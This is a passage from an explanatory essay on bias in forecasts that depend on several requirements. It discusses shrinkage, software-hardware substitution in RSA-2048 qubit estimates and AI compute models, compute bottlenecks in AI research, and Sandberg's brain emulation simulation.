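The late and early errors are therefore compatible, and the later raw estimate contains both. Failing to shrink the estimates makes it 3.2 years later, and ignoring the remaining uncertainty makes it 1.3 years earlier, so it is 1.9 years too late overall. A forecaster who learns about merge bias and responds by simulating around the same raw estimates corrects only the smaller error, which makes the forecast worse.

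The estimated date is too late on average when the forecaster treats noisy estimates as correct means, with or without a simulation. It is too early on average when the forecaster has correct means but takes the later one without allowing for the remaining uncertainty. There is no bias when the forecaster shrinks the estimates correctly and then simulates from the remaining uncertainty. There is almost none when one requirement is almost certain to be met last and the estimates are good enough to show which one.

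The amount of noise affects the size of these errors but not their direction. With 4 years of noise instead of 8, the later raw estimate is 0.5 years late, simulation around the raw estimates gives a date 1.0 year late, and the later shrunken estimate is 0.5 years early. With extremely noisy estimates, shrinkage pulls both dates close to 2040, so the later one is about 4.5 years early, the same error as in the original single-date forecast.

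### Shrinkage without a trustworthy prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was to treat value estimates with some skepticism and combine them with prior estimates. When the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, the rule is:

shrunken date = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

where w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The correction can be large in a single forecast. Suppose the estimates are 2034 for the software and 2056 for the hardware. A simulation around these dates gives a mean of 2056.1 for the last date, since the hardware looks almost certain to be last. Shrinking the estimates under the prior in the table gives 2037 and 2048, and a simulation from the posterior gives a mean of 2048.3. The estimates are 22 years apart, but the expected gap between the true dates is 11 years. A wide gap between estimates is weaker evidence of a clear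 bottleneck than it appears, because noise also produces wide gaps.

Shrinkage can also change which requirement looks likely to be met last. Suppose the software estimate is 2056 with 12 years of noise and the hardware estimate is 2050 with 4 years. The rule weights the software estimate by 0.31 and the hardware estimate by 0.8, which moves the dates to about 2045 for software and 2048 for hardware. Hardware is then the more likely bottleneck.

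One objection is that someone has to supply the prior. Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf, or probability density function, is the curve that describes a distribution.) An insurer can base a prior on thousands of similar claims, but someone forecasting a machine that nobody has built may have only a handful of past technologies to compare it with, and has to decide which are similar enough to count.

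A poor prior can introduce more bias than it was meant to remove. Suppose the true dates center on 2050, but the forecaster uses a prior centered on 2040. The true last date averages 2054.5. Simulation from the mistaken posterior gives 2049.5, which is 5 years early, while the later raw estimate gives 2056.4, which is 1.9 years late. In this example, the full correction has less bias than the later raw estimate only if the prior's center is within about 4 years of the right date.

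Misjudging the noise causes a smaller error. When the estimates have 8 years of noise, a forecaster who has the right prior but believes the noise is 4 years gets a simulated date about one year late. If the forecaster believes it is 16 years, the date is about 0.3 years early.

A forecaster can address the objection by estimating the prior from the estimates themselves. Berman and colleagues tested a method that does this by pulling each result toward the average of all the results, using their spread to decide how far. They note that it works best with many results, because a few give only a rough idea of how much the true values vary. With just software and hardware, the forecaster has a single gap, and noise alone would produce an average gap of 9 years even if the true dates were equal. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can cause an error in the other direction when one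 result really is far from the rest. For example, under the prior in the table, a requirement whose true date is 2060 would have a shrunken date of 2050 on average.

Other corrections don't need a prior. A forecaster could ask one panel of experts which requirement will be last and use a second, independent panel's estimate of that requirement's date. The second panel's errors don't affect the selection, so its estimate is unbiased for the requirement chosen. But the first panel will sometimes choose the wrong requirement, which makes the machine's estimated date too early. With 8-year noise and the true dates in the table, the estimate averages 2043.2, or 1.3 years early. Van Hasselt showed that the downward bias of methods that split the data this way can be larger than the upward bias of the plain maximum.

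Bootstrap bias correction uses simulation to estimate the late bias and then subtracts it. In the table, simulating around the raw estimates gives a date 1.4 years later than the later raw estimate. Subtracting 1.4 years from 2046.4 gives about 2045, which is less than half a year late. The correction is weaker when the true dates are equal, leaving 2.6 of the original 4.5 years of bias. Berman and colleagues explain that the standard bootstrap is unreliable at such ties even with a lot of data.

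In their simulations, no method of estimating the value of the truly best option had the least bias in every case. The plain maximum did best when the true differences were large, the bootstrap when they were moderate, and a version of the two-panel method when there were none. A forecaster would need to know roughly how far apart the true dates are to choose a method. The bootstrap also requires an estimate of the noise. Disagreement among experts gives some indication of the noise but doesn't reflect any error they share.

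## When better software can make up for weaker hardware

The calculations so far estimate the year in which each requirement, software and hardware, passes a fixed threshold. But a program that does the same work with a tenth of the arithmetic can run on a computer a tenth as fast. *Substitution* means making up for less of one requirement with more of another. Where substitution is possible, a forecaster who fixes a threshold for each requirement usually asks for more than the machine needs, so the date comes out too late even if every component estimate is right.

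Suppose the machine needs 8 *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) more *effective compute* than exists today. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a tenfold gain in either counts as one order of magnitude. If hardware adds 0.5 orders a year and software adds 0.3, the total grows by 0.8 a year and the machine arrives in 10 years. A forecaster who uses an AND gate instead has to divide the 8 orders between the two requirements in advance:

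| Hardware threshold | Software threshold | Hardware ready | Software ready | Forecast for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 years | 13.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 5 | 3 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 6 | 2 | 12 years | 6.7 years | 12 years |
| 8 | 0 | 16 years | now | 16 years |

The last row describes someone who takes today's software as given and waits for hardware that can run it.

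### Why no fixed split arrives sooner

Let H and S be the orders of magnitude that hardware and software have gained by some year, and let *a* and *b* be their respective thresholds, with *a* + *b* = 8. The AND gate's condition is met in the first year when H is at least *a* and S is at least *b*. H + S is then at least 8, so the total must have reached 8 by that year. Requiring a fixed split therefore never gives an earlier date than requiring only the total.

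A tie requires the gate to open just as the total reaches 8. At that moment H + S equals *a* + *b*, and neither H nor S is below its threshold. If one were above its threshold, the other would have to be below, so H must equal *a* and S must equal *b*. With smooth progress, the only split that produces a tie is the one that matches the progress made on each requirement by then, which here is 5 and 3.

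The proof doesn't depend on steady growth rates, and it holds separately in every possible future. But the split that has hardware and software reach their targets at the same time differs from one future to the next, and the forecaster has to choose a split before knowing which future will happen. Suppose hardware might add 0.4 or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and software 0.2 or 0.4, with all four combinations equally likely. The machine arrives in 10.3 years on average. A split of 5 orders for hardware and 3 for software, which was exactly right at the average rates, gives an average estimate of 12.7 years. The best fixed split gives 12.2.

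Forecasting the total also avoids most of the merge bias described earlier, because fast hardware progress offsets slow software progress, just as a cheap satellite component offset an expensive one. A single-date forecast that uses the average growth rates gives 10 years, which is only 0.3 years too early.

All this applies only when the hardware and software thresholds add up to the real requirement. A forecaster who required 4 orders of magnitude from hardware and 2 from software would estimate 8 years, which is 2 years too early.

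### Fewer qubits for the same task

Quantum computing offers unusually good evidence of how better software can replace hardware, because researchers have repeatedly estimated the hardware needed for the same task. That task is factoring the 2,048-bit numbers behind RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do this efficiently. The estimates usually count *physical qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine must combine hundreds or more of them into each reliable *logical qubit*.

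Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits, or 16 million if it ran for six days. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both papers assume the same hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit connects to its neighbors, one error per 1,000 operations, and the same operating speeds. The whole reduction in qubits therefore came from better algorithms and error correction, which count as software here.

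Some of the fall from 20 million qubits came from letting the computation run longer. The detailed 2025 design uses about 898,000 qubits for five days, or 4.5 million qubit-days, which is only about a quarter less than the 5.9 million qubit-days of the fast 2019 design. But slowing the 2019 design to six days reduced its qubit count by only a fifth, and the 2025 design uses about one-eighteenth as many qubits as that slower version.

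The 18-fold fall in the number of qubits required matters for forecasting when a machine will be able to break RSA-2048 within a week. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, a forecast that kept the threshold at 16 million would give a date more than eight years later than one that used the 2025 threshold. Gidney and Ekerå also list an earlier estimate, from 2012, of 1 billion qubits under similar hardware assumptions. The requirement fell by roughly 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2025, and at about the same rate after 2019.

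Estimates from 2026 change either the software or the assumed hardware. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) keeps Gidney's hardware assumptions and saves work by looking up table entries for several parts of the calculation at once. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses a search driven by language models to cut the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic operations, from about 6.5 billion in Gidney's design. On the hardware side, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that store more logical qubits in the same number of physical ones, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes qubits free of one of the two main kinds of error.

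| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, smaller version | 16 million | 6 days | Flat grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå, fast version | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney | under 1 million | under a week | Flat grid |
| Sharma and Lau, smaller version | under 1 million | 2.7 days | Flat grid |
| Sharma and Lau, fast version | 3.2 million | 16 hours | Flat grid |
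| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 139,000 | 1 week | More connections per qubit |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, smaller version | under 100,000 | 1 month | More connections per qubit |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | about 23,000 | 3.1 days | One kind of error absent |

The last three rows replace a large number of ordinary qubits with a smaller number of more demanding ones, so they don't show a further fall in the same requirement. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others in a layout that isn't flat. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues think a larger machine with simpler connections is probably easier to build. A forecast that combined the lowest qubit count with the date for the simplest hardware would be too early, because nobody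 has designed a machine that has both.

Substitution also has limits. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and Sharma and Lau's smaller version mainly saves time. The error rate is a stricter limit. If it is above the threshold of the error-correcting code, adding qubits, however many, introduces errors faster than the code can remove them. For this reason, Babbush and colleagues argue that progress in quantum computing comes in jumps, as engineers pass such thresholds, and that the number of qubits is a poor measure of it. They also say that algorithm research reduces the hardware needed while the hardware itself improves, so their account includes both cases where software can make up for weaker hardware and cases where it cannot.

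### Measured software progress in AI

In AI, the comparable measure is how quickly the amount of compute needed to train a model to a given level falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates of this rate and cites growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the physical compute used for training. The table below assumes 4.5 times a year and applies each estimate to a milestone that needs 8 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

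| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, hardware only | 1× | 0 | 12.2 years |
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5× | 0.18 | 9.6 years |
| Pretraining, largest models (2025) | 2.5× | 0.40 | 7.6 years |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3× | 0.48 | 7.1 years |
| All stages of training (2025) | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.7 years |
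| All stages of training (2026) | 10× | 1.0 | 4.8 years |

Even the lowest estimate of software progress brings the date forward by more than two and a half years. But the dates that account for software progress still differ by almost five years, so counting hardware and software together doesn't make the forecast precise. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

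Adding some measurements of progress to a hardware trend can produce a misleading forecast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 each year. Adding the full price decline to the hardware trend would count the hardware gains twice and make the forecast date too early. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures how efficiently later models reach a level that others may already have reached. A forecast of a new capability needs the rate at the frontier, which could be lower.

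Adding the two trends also assumes that software would improve just as fast if hardware stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Together with estimates from other papers, these experiments explained less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency at small scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

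Most of the missing gain seems to appear only with larger amounts of computing. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the amount of computing used in 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with training data explained 88 percent of the gain they could account for, measured in orders of magnitude.

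Past trends don't easily show whether software progress depends on hardware, because both kinds of input grew together. In the running example, software might add 0.3 orders a year regardless of hardware, or it might add 0.6 orders for every order that hardware adds. On the present trend, both descriptions give 0.3 orders a year and put the machine 10 years away. If hardware growth fell by half, to 0.25 orders a year, the machine would take 14.5 years if software progress were independent, but 20 years if software slowed along with hardware.

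Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from separate software improvements overlap. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A forecaster who estimates a software trend by multiplying published improvements will therefore tend to forecast a date that is too early.

### Compute-based forecasts of AI

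The best-known quantitative forecasts of AI multiply software and hardware into a single quantity, effective compute, instead of treating them as separate requirements. They estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs and when it will reach that level. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how these models developed.

Early forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared computers' speed with the number of operations the human brain performs each second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the computing needed to *train* a system comparable to the brain. Cotra converted expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent extra computing, so software and hardware counted toward one threshold. The resulting median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work, was 2050.

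Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the effective-compute threshold but made the growth of software and hardware depend on AI. It divides research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. The model also includes rising spending on training. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, has a similar structure.

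The AI Futures Model of December 2025 sets its threshold, the effective compute needed to automate coding fully, by extrapolating a trend in AI's *time horizon* rather than by using the brain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizon as the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The model then estimates how quickly AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose and interpret experiments, and how much a shortage of computing for those experiments slows progress.

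Each model lets software and hardware make up for each other, but leaves out other requirements. According to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published it, Davidson's framework assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods. If AGI needs an entirely new kind of algorithm, more computing can't make up for not having it, and the model's date is too early.

The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. One of its authors moved a median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown errors in the model. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and production, and the possibility that laboratories will switch to research that needs less computing. Those omissions make the later stages of its forecast too slow.

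The threshold is also uncertain. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, the two main uncertainties were how to measure algorithmic progress and how much real work a given amount of effective compute can automate. Allowing substitution corrects how the forecaster combines the inputs, but the forecaster still has to estimate the total needed. The section "What scored forecasts show" covers how accurate these models have been.

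### When the weakest input sets the limit

Some requirements can't replace each other at all. A larger engine doesn't help a car that is missing a wheel. Economists call such inputs *complements*. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how far inputs can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

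For two inputs *x* and *y* with equal weights, the standard formula is:

output = (½*xʳ* + ½*yʳ*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *x* × *y*, so output depends only on the product of the two inputs, as it does with effective compute. As σ falls toward zero, *r* becomes a very large negative number, the term for the smaller input outweighs the other, and output approaches the smaller input. The limiting case, σ = 0, is the AND gate. Output then reaches a given level only when both inputs have reached it, so the date is the later of their two dates.

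The table applies the formula to the running example. Both inputs start at 1, and one grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year while the other grows by 0.3. The machine needs an output of 10,000, which at σ = 1 corresponds to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Elasticity, σ | Output from inputs of 100 and 1 | Machine arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AND gate) | 1 | 13.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.3 years |
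| 0.61 | 2.7 | 11.8 years |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 10.6 years |
| 1 (effective compute) | 10 | 10.0 years |
| Unlimited | 50.5 | 8.6 years |

At an elasticity of 0.61, software and hardware are complements. A forecaster who uses the AND gate, with a threshold of 4 for each, predicts a date 1.5 years too late. One who uses effective compute, which treats the two as freely tradeable, predicts a date 1.8 years too early. Effective compute is therefore not always the more accurate method, even when better software can partly make up for weaker hardware.

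Any elasticity below 1 also limits what one input can achieve alone. At 0.5, with equal weights, an unlimited supply of one input can at most double the output. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI, in which a process has two necessary parts and its total computing is the sum of what each part uses. If each part uses half the computing, reducing one part's use to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. AI that is good at improving one part might cause a burst of progress that ends once the other part accounts for nearly all the computing.

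### Compute bottlenecks in AI research

The elasticity matters most in the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. AI research needs cognitive labor, from people or AI, and computing power for experiments. If the two are strong complements, a vast supply of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor and computing are easy to substitute for each other.

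But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near the frontier needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu used the same 27 observations but counted frontier-sized experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the AND-gate case. This supports nearly the opposite conclusion from the estimate based on raw computing.

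The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was one-third of training computing at every company and in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence inconclusive in September 2026. They suggested giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

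*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies another pair of complements. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone eventually leaves the tasks only humans can do as the bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. In the model, AI progress can keep accelerating with fixed computing and human labor only if both improve fast enough.

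Tadepalli measured efficiency and capability each as a return on research effort, with 1 as the level needed for acceleration. For the elasticity between research tasks, the main calculation used GATE's value of 0.61, and simulations covered a range from 0 to 0.83. The median return was 1.07 for efficiency and 2.01 for capability, both above 1, but the median of the lower of the two returns in each simulation was 0.99. Efficiency was high enough in 56 percent of simulations and capability in 85 percent, but both were high enough in only 49 percent, so acceleration was about as likely as not in the simulations. Comparing the two medians with 1 would wrongly suggest that it was likely. Estimating a date by taking the later of the best guesses for software and hardware involves the same error.

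Uncertainty about the elasticity accounted for only 2 percent of the uncertainty in the result, compared with 45 percent for the rate of efficiency progress. The elasticity affects only the capability condition in this model, and efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. The model also excludes shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it doesn't answer the question Whitfill and Wu were trying to settle.

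### Moving effort to the slower requirement

Even when two requirements can't replace each other, the people working on them may be able to switch. The strict gate discussed earlier needs 4 orders of magnitude from both hardware and software. At the original rates, the hardware is ready in year 8, but the software has gained only 2.4 orders by then and needs another 5.3 years. If funders had moved effort from hardware to software at the start, so that each gained 0.4 orders a year, both would have been ready in year 10, the same date as with full substitution. This assumes that slowing hardware progress speeds up software progress by the same amount.

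Companies do shift resources this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies can also spend more on a scarce input without spending less on another. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that scientific work in the physical world will lag behind digital work, but that the lag will attract money and effort to speed up the physical work.

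A forecaster who extrapolates each requirement separately can miss this response. The software trend of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year reflects the money and talent that went into software during the period measured. Extending it for 13 years assumes that nobody will add more, even once software is the only thing delaying a valuable machine, so the estimated date comes out too late.

Reallocation helps less when extra effort brings diminishing returns. Suppose funders double the effort on software once the hardware is ready, in year 8. If that doubles the speed of progress, the machine arrives in year 10.7 instead of 13.3. But researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the effort therefore raises the speed by only 41 percent, the machine arrives in year 11.8.

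It also takes time to train specialists and build factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for fixed lags of a few years before more AI research effort produces technological progress. Adding a two-year lag to the last calculation moves the date to year 12.4, so the late response has saved less than a year. Even large budgets may not help quickly when suppliers can't expand. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and in the short run one company's extra chips may leave fewer for other companies.

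People can't direct money to a bottleneck they haven't recognized, and more money can't speed up an experiment that has to run for a fixed time. In those cases the original dates don't change, and if the lagging input also has no substitute, the AND gate is the right model.

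## A brain emulation forecast built on the last arrival

A *whole brain emulation* is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a brain in enough detail to behave as the brain would, and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has yet made a faithful one, even of a worm's brain. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when a human emulation could first arrive. An emulation needs hardware that can run the program at an affordable price, a technology for scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program, so it arrives when the last of these does.

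Sandberg combined the three dates by Monte Carlo simulation, so the forecast has no merge bias. Any error must come from the inputs or from how the model connects them.

### How each run draws its dates

The hardware date takes four steps:

1. The model draws the level of detail that the emulation needs, from a scale that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had defined. Nobody knows which level is enough. The draw centers on detailed electrophysiology, the electrical behavior of individual neurons, and typically varies by about one level.
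2. That level fixes how many neurons, synapses or molecules the program has to simulate, and so how much computing power it needs.
3. The model draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so the median budget is about $32 million.
4. The model draws a curve for computing power per dollar. Sandberg resampled historical data at random and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, since physical limits must eventually slow the growth. Each resampling gives a different curve. By 2100, the top and bottom of the 90 percent range differ by 37 orders of magnitude.

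The hardware date is the first year in which the budget is enough to buy the required computing power. If the curve levels off too low, there is no hardware date.

The model starts both scanning and neuroscience in the year when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins, which is drawn at random from the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes about a decade, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years because Sandberg thought it the hardest part to estimate. If every starting year is equally likely, the shared start gives the two completion dates a correlation of only about 0.2.

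In one run, the hardware might become affordable in 2045 and the research might start in 2028. If scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 31, scanning is ready in 2040 and neuroscience in 2059, so the emulation arrives in 2059.

### Results from two sets of computing data

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times with computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. These figures cover only the runs in which an emulation arrived. In 20 percent of all runs, the hardware never became good enough.

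Earlier versions of the model used data that William Nordhaus published in 2001. The median was then 2059 and the middle half of the dates ran from 2047 to 2074, but the hardware never became good enough in 51 percent of runs. Sandberg reports how often each requirement came last among successful runs. Multiplying by the success rate gives the share of all runs:

| Last to arrive | Koh and Magee, successful runs | Koh and Magee, all runs | Nordhaus, successful runs | Nordhaus, all runs |
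|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 45% | 32% | 16% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 28% | 51% | 25% |
| Scanning | 8% | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Hardware never sufficient | – | 20% | – | 51% |

Replacing Koh and Magee's data with Nordhaus's changes the main bottleneck among successful runs from hardware to neuroscience. But the share of all runs in which hardware was either last or never sufficient hardly changes, from 65 percent with Koh and Magee's data to 67 percent with Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's data imply a lower ceiling on computing power, so in many runs where hardware would have arrived last, it never arrived, and those runs no longer count as successful.

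The median moved little for the same reason. The runs that dropped out would mostly have been late ones, and the model draws the scanning and neuroscience dates the same way for both datasets. Part of the five-year shift is real, since Nordhaus's data also produce more arrivals before 2040. But across all runs, the chance of having an emulation by a given date differs far more than the medians do. With Koh and Magee's data, 40 percent of runs succeed by 2064, while with Nordhaus's only 37 percent do by 2074.

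The shape of the computing curve matters more than the dataset. Sandberg also tried a pure exponential, which has no ceiling. The median moved to 2115, and hardware was usually the last to arrive. The exponential follows the long-term trend and misses the faster growth after 2000, so it reaches the required computing power decades later.

### The direction of each error

Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". A wrong guess can move the date either way, but random errors in the three guesses make it too late on average, unless Sandberg had already shrunk the guesses toward a sound prior. Exaggerating the uncertainty also makes the date too late. If two independent requirements have the same mean date and each is uncertain by 15 years, doubling the uncertainty of one moves the mean of the last date about 5 years later. The 30-year figure for neuroscience is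 therefore an important input, and little evidence supports it.

The model also draws the required level of detail independently of progress in neuroscience. Researchers might learn that an emulation needs more detail than they had thought, which would make the forecast too early. But better understanding also shows them what they can leave out, which lowers the hardware requirement. Better programming lowers it too. A 2026 post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it would speed up a simulation by 10 to 50 times. Sandberg's model has no term for such gains, so its forecast tends to be too late. It also requires the emulation to run in real time, although a project willing to accept a slower one could succeed sooner.

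The model also makes the date too late by leaving out the feedback between scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg notes that good scans would probably speed up neuroscience, and that advances in neuroscience would probably speed up scanning.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, economist Robin Hanson objected that the version using Nordhaus's data has the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040 and keeps budgets fixed, as if economic growth had stopped. Both assumptions make the hardware arrive later or never. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a budget ten times as large brings the hardware about five years sooner.

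Removing the cost floor would make emulation more likely by any given year, but it could still make Sandberg's published median later. The median includes only runs that succeed, and without the floor, runs that now fail would succeed too, many of them late.

The published median excludes failed runs, so it is biased early as an estimate of when emulation will arrive. If every run is counted, the median with Koh and Magee's data moves from 2064 to the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data there is no median date, because fewer than half the runs ever succeed. Sandberg also assumes that neuroscientists can solve the problem of interpreting a scan, and no date is right if they can't.

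The model omits some requirements, which also makes its date early. It sets no limit on the cost of scanning and ignores the cost of energy, although some of its emulations would use more electricity than the world now produces.

Finally, the model treats scanning and neuroscience as parallel tasks, but parts of them have to happen in sequence. The 2026 post gives an example schedule for a world that already has AGI. Working out how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the result on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. Done mostly one after another, these steps would take about 7 to 20 months. A model that treated them as parallel and used the latest finish time would give 3 to 12 months.

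Nobody has measured the size of these errors, and some of them interact. Changing from an S-shaped curve to an exponential moved the median by 51 years, which could outweigh all the others, so it is unclear whether the forecast is too early or too late overall.

### Hardware overhang

If hardware is ready before another requirement, computing power keeps getting cheaper while the project waits. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang in AI as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software is ready. Many more systems could then quickly follow the first.

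In the example run above, the hardware is ready in 2045 and the neuroscience in 2059. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a budget that buys enough hardware for one emulation in 2045 buys enough for 128 in 2059. The size of the overhang therefore depends on the gap between the hardware date and the last date, so it can't be estimated from a forecast of the last date alone.

Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. When hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project has spent its budget of up to $1 billion on one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the top quarter of results reach several billion emulations and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. These extremes occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late, and Sandberg was unsure how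 seriously to take them.

The order of arrival also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers can emulate small animals for years before they have enough computing power to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem to make no progress for a long time and then succeed suddenly, when cheap hardware is already plentiful.

### The requirements in 2025 and 2026

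Hardware came last in most of Sandberg's successful runs, but researchers now see experimental data as the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all three requirements.

They found the hardware requirement as uncertain as it was in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom put it between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. They estimate that emulating a human brain with a moderately detailed model of each neuron would take a cluster comparable to the largest ones built for AI. One of these, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 chips that together could in theory perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. The neuron model leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories.

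The 2026 post does include such changes and estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Its author says an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculation, so the figure deserves some caution. At the post's price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget range. But if an emulation needs 10³⁰ operations per second, even Colossus falls short by a factor of 10 billion. Closing that gap would take 50 years at a tenfold improvement every five years. The hardware may be nearly ready or may still come last, depending on how much computation an emulation needs, which only neuroscience research can establish.

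Sandberg assumed that storage would be adequate many years before processing power, which now looks wrong. A leading supercomputer of 2024 had about 42,400 times the processing power of one from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the links between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains. In the largest simulation they describe, 14,012 chips ran 86 billion simplified neurons at least 65 times slower than real time, with connections estimated from brain imaging.

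Scanning is much further from human scale. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole. At present speeds, scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Sandberg's figure of a decade for scanning is therefore plausible only for a project of industrial size.

Costs are falling quickly, though. Reconstructing a neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons (2026) calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require lowering the cost to about one cent per neuron. Much of the present cost comes from paying people to correct errors in the traced neurons, and a 2025 AI system reportedly made that work 84 times faster on good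 images.

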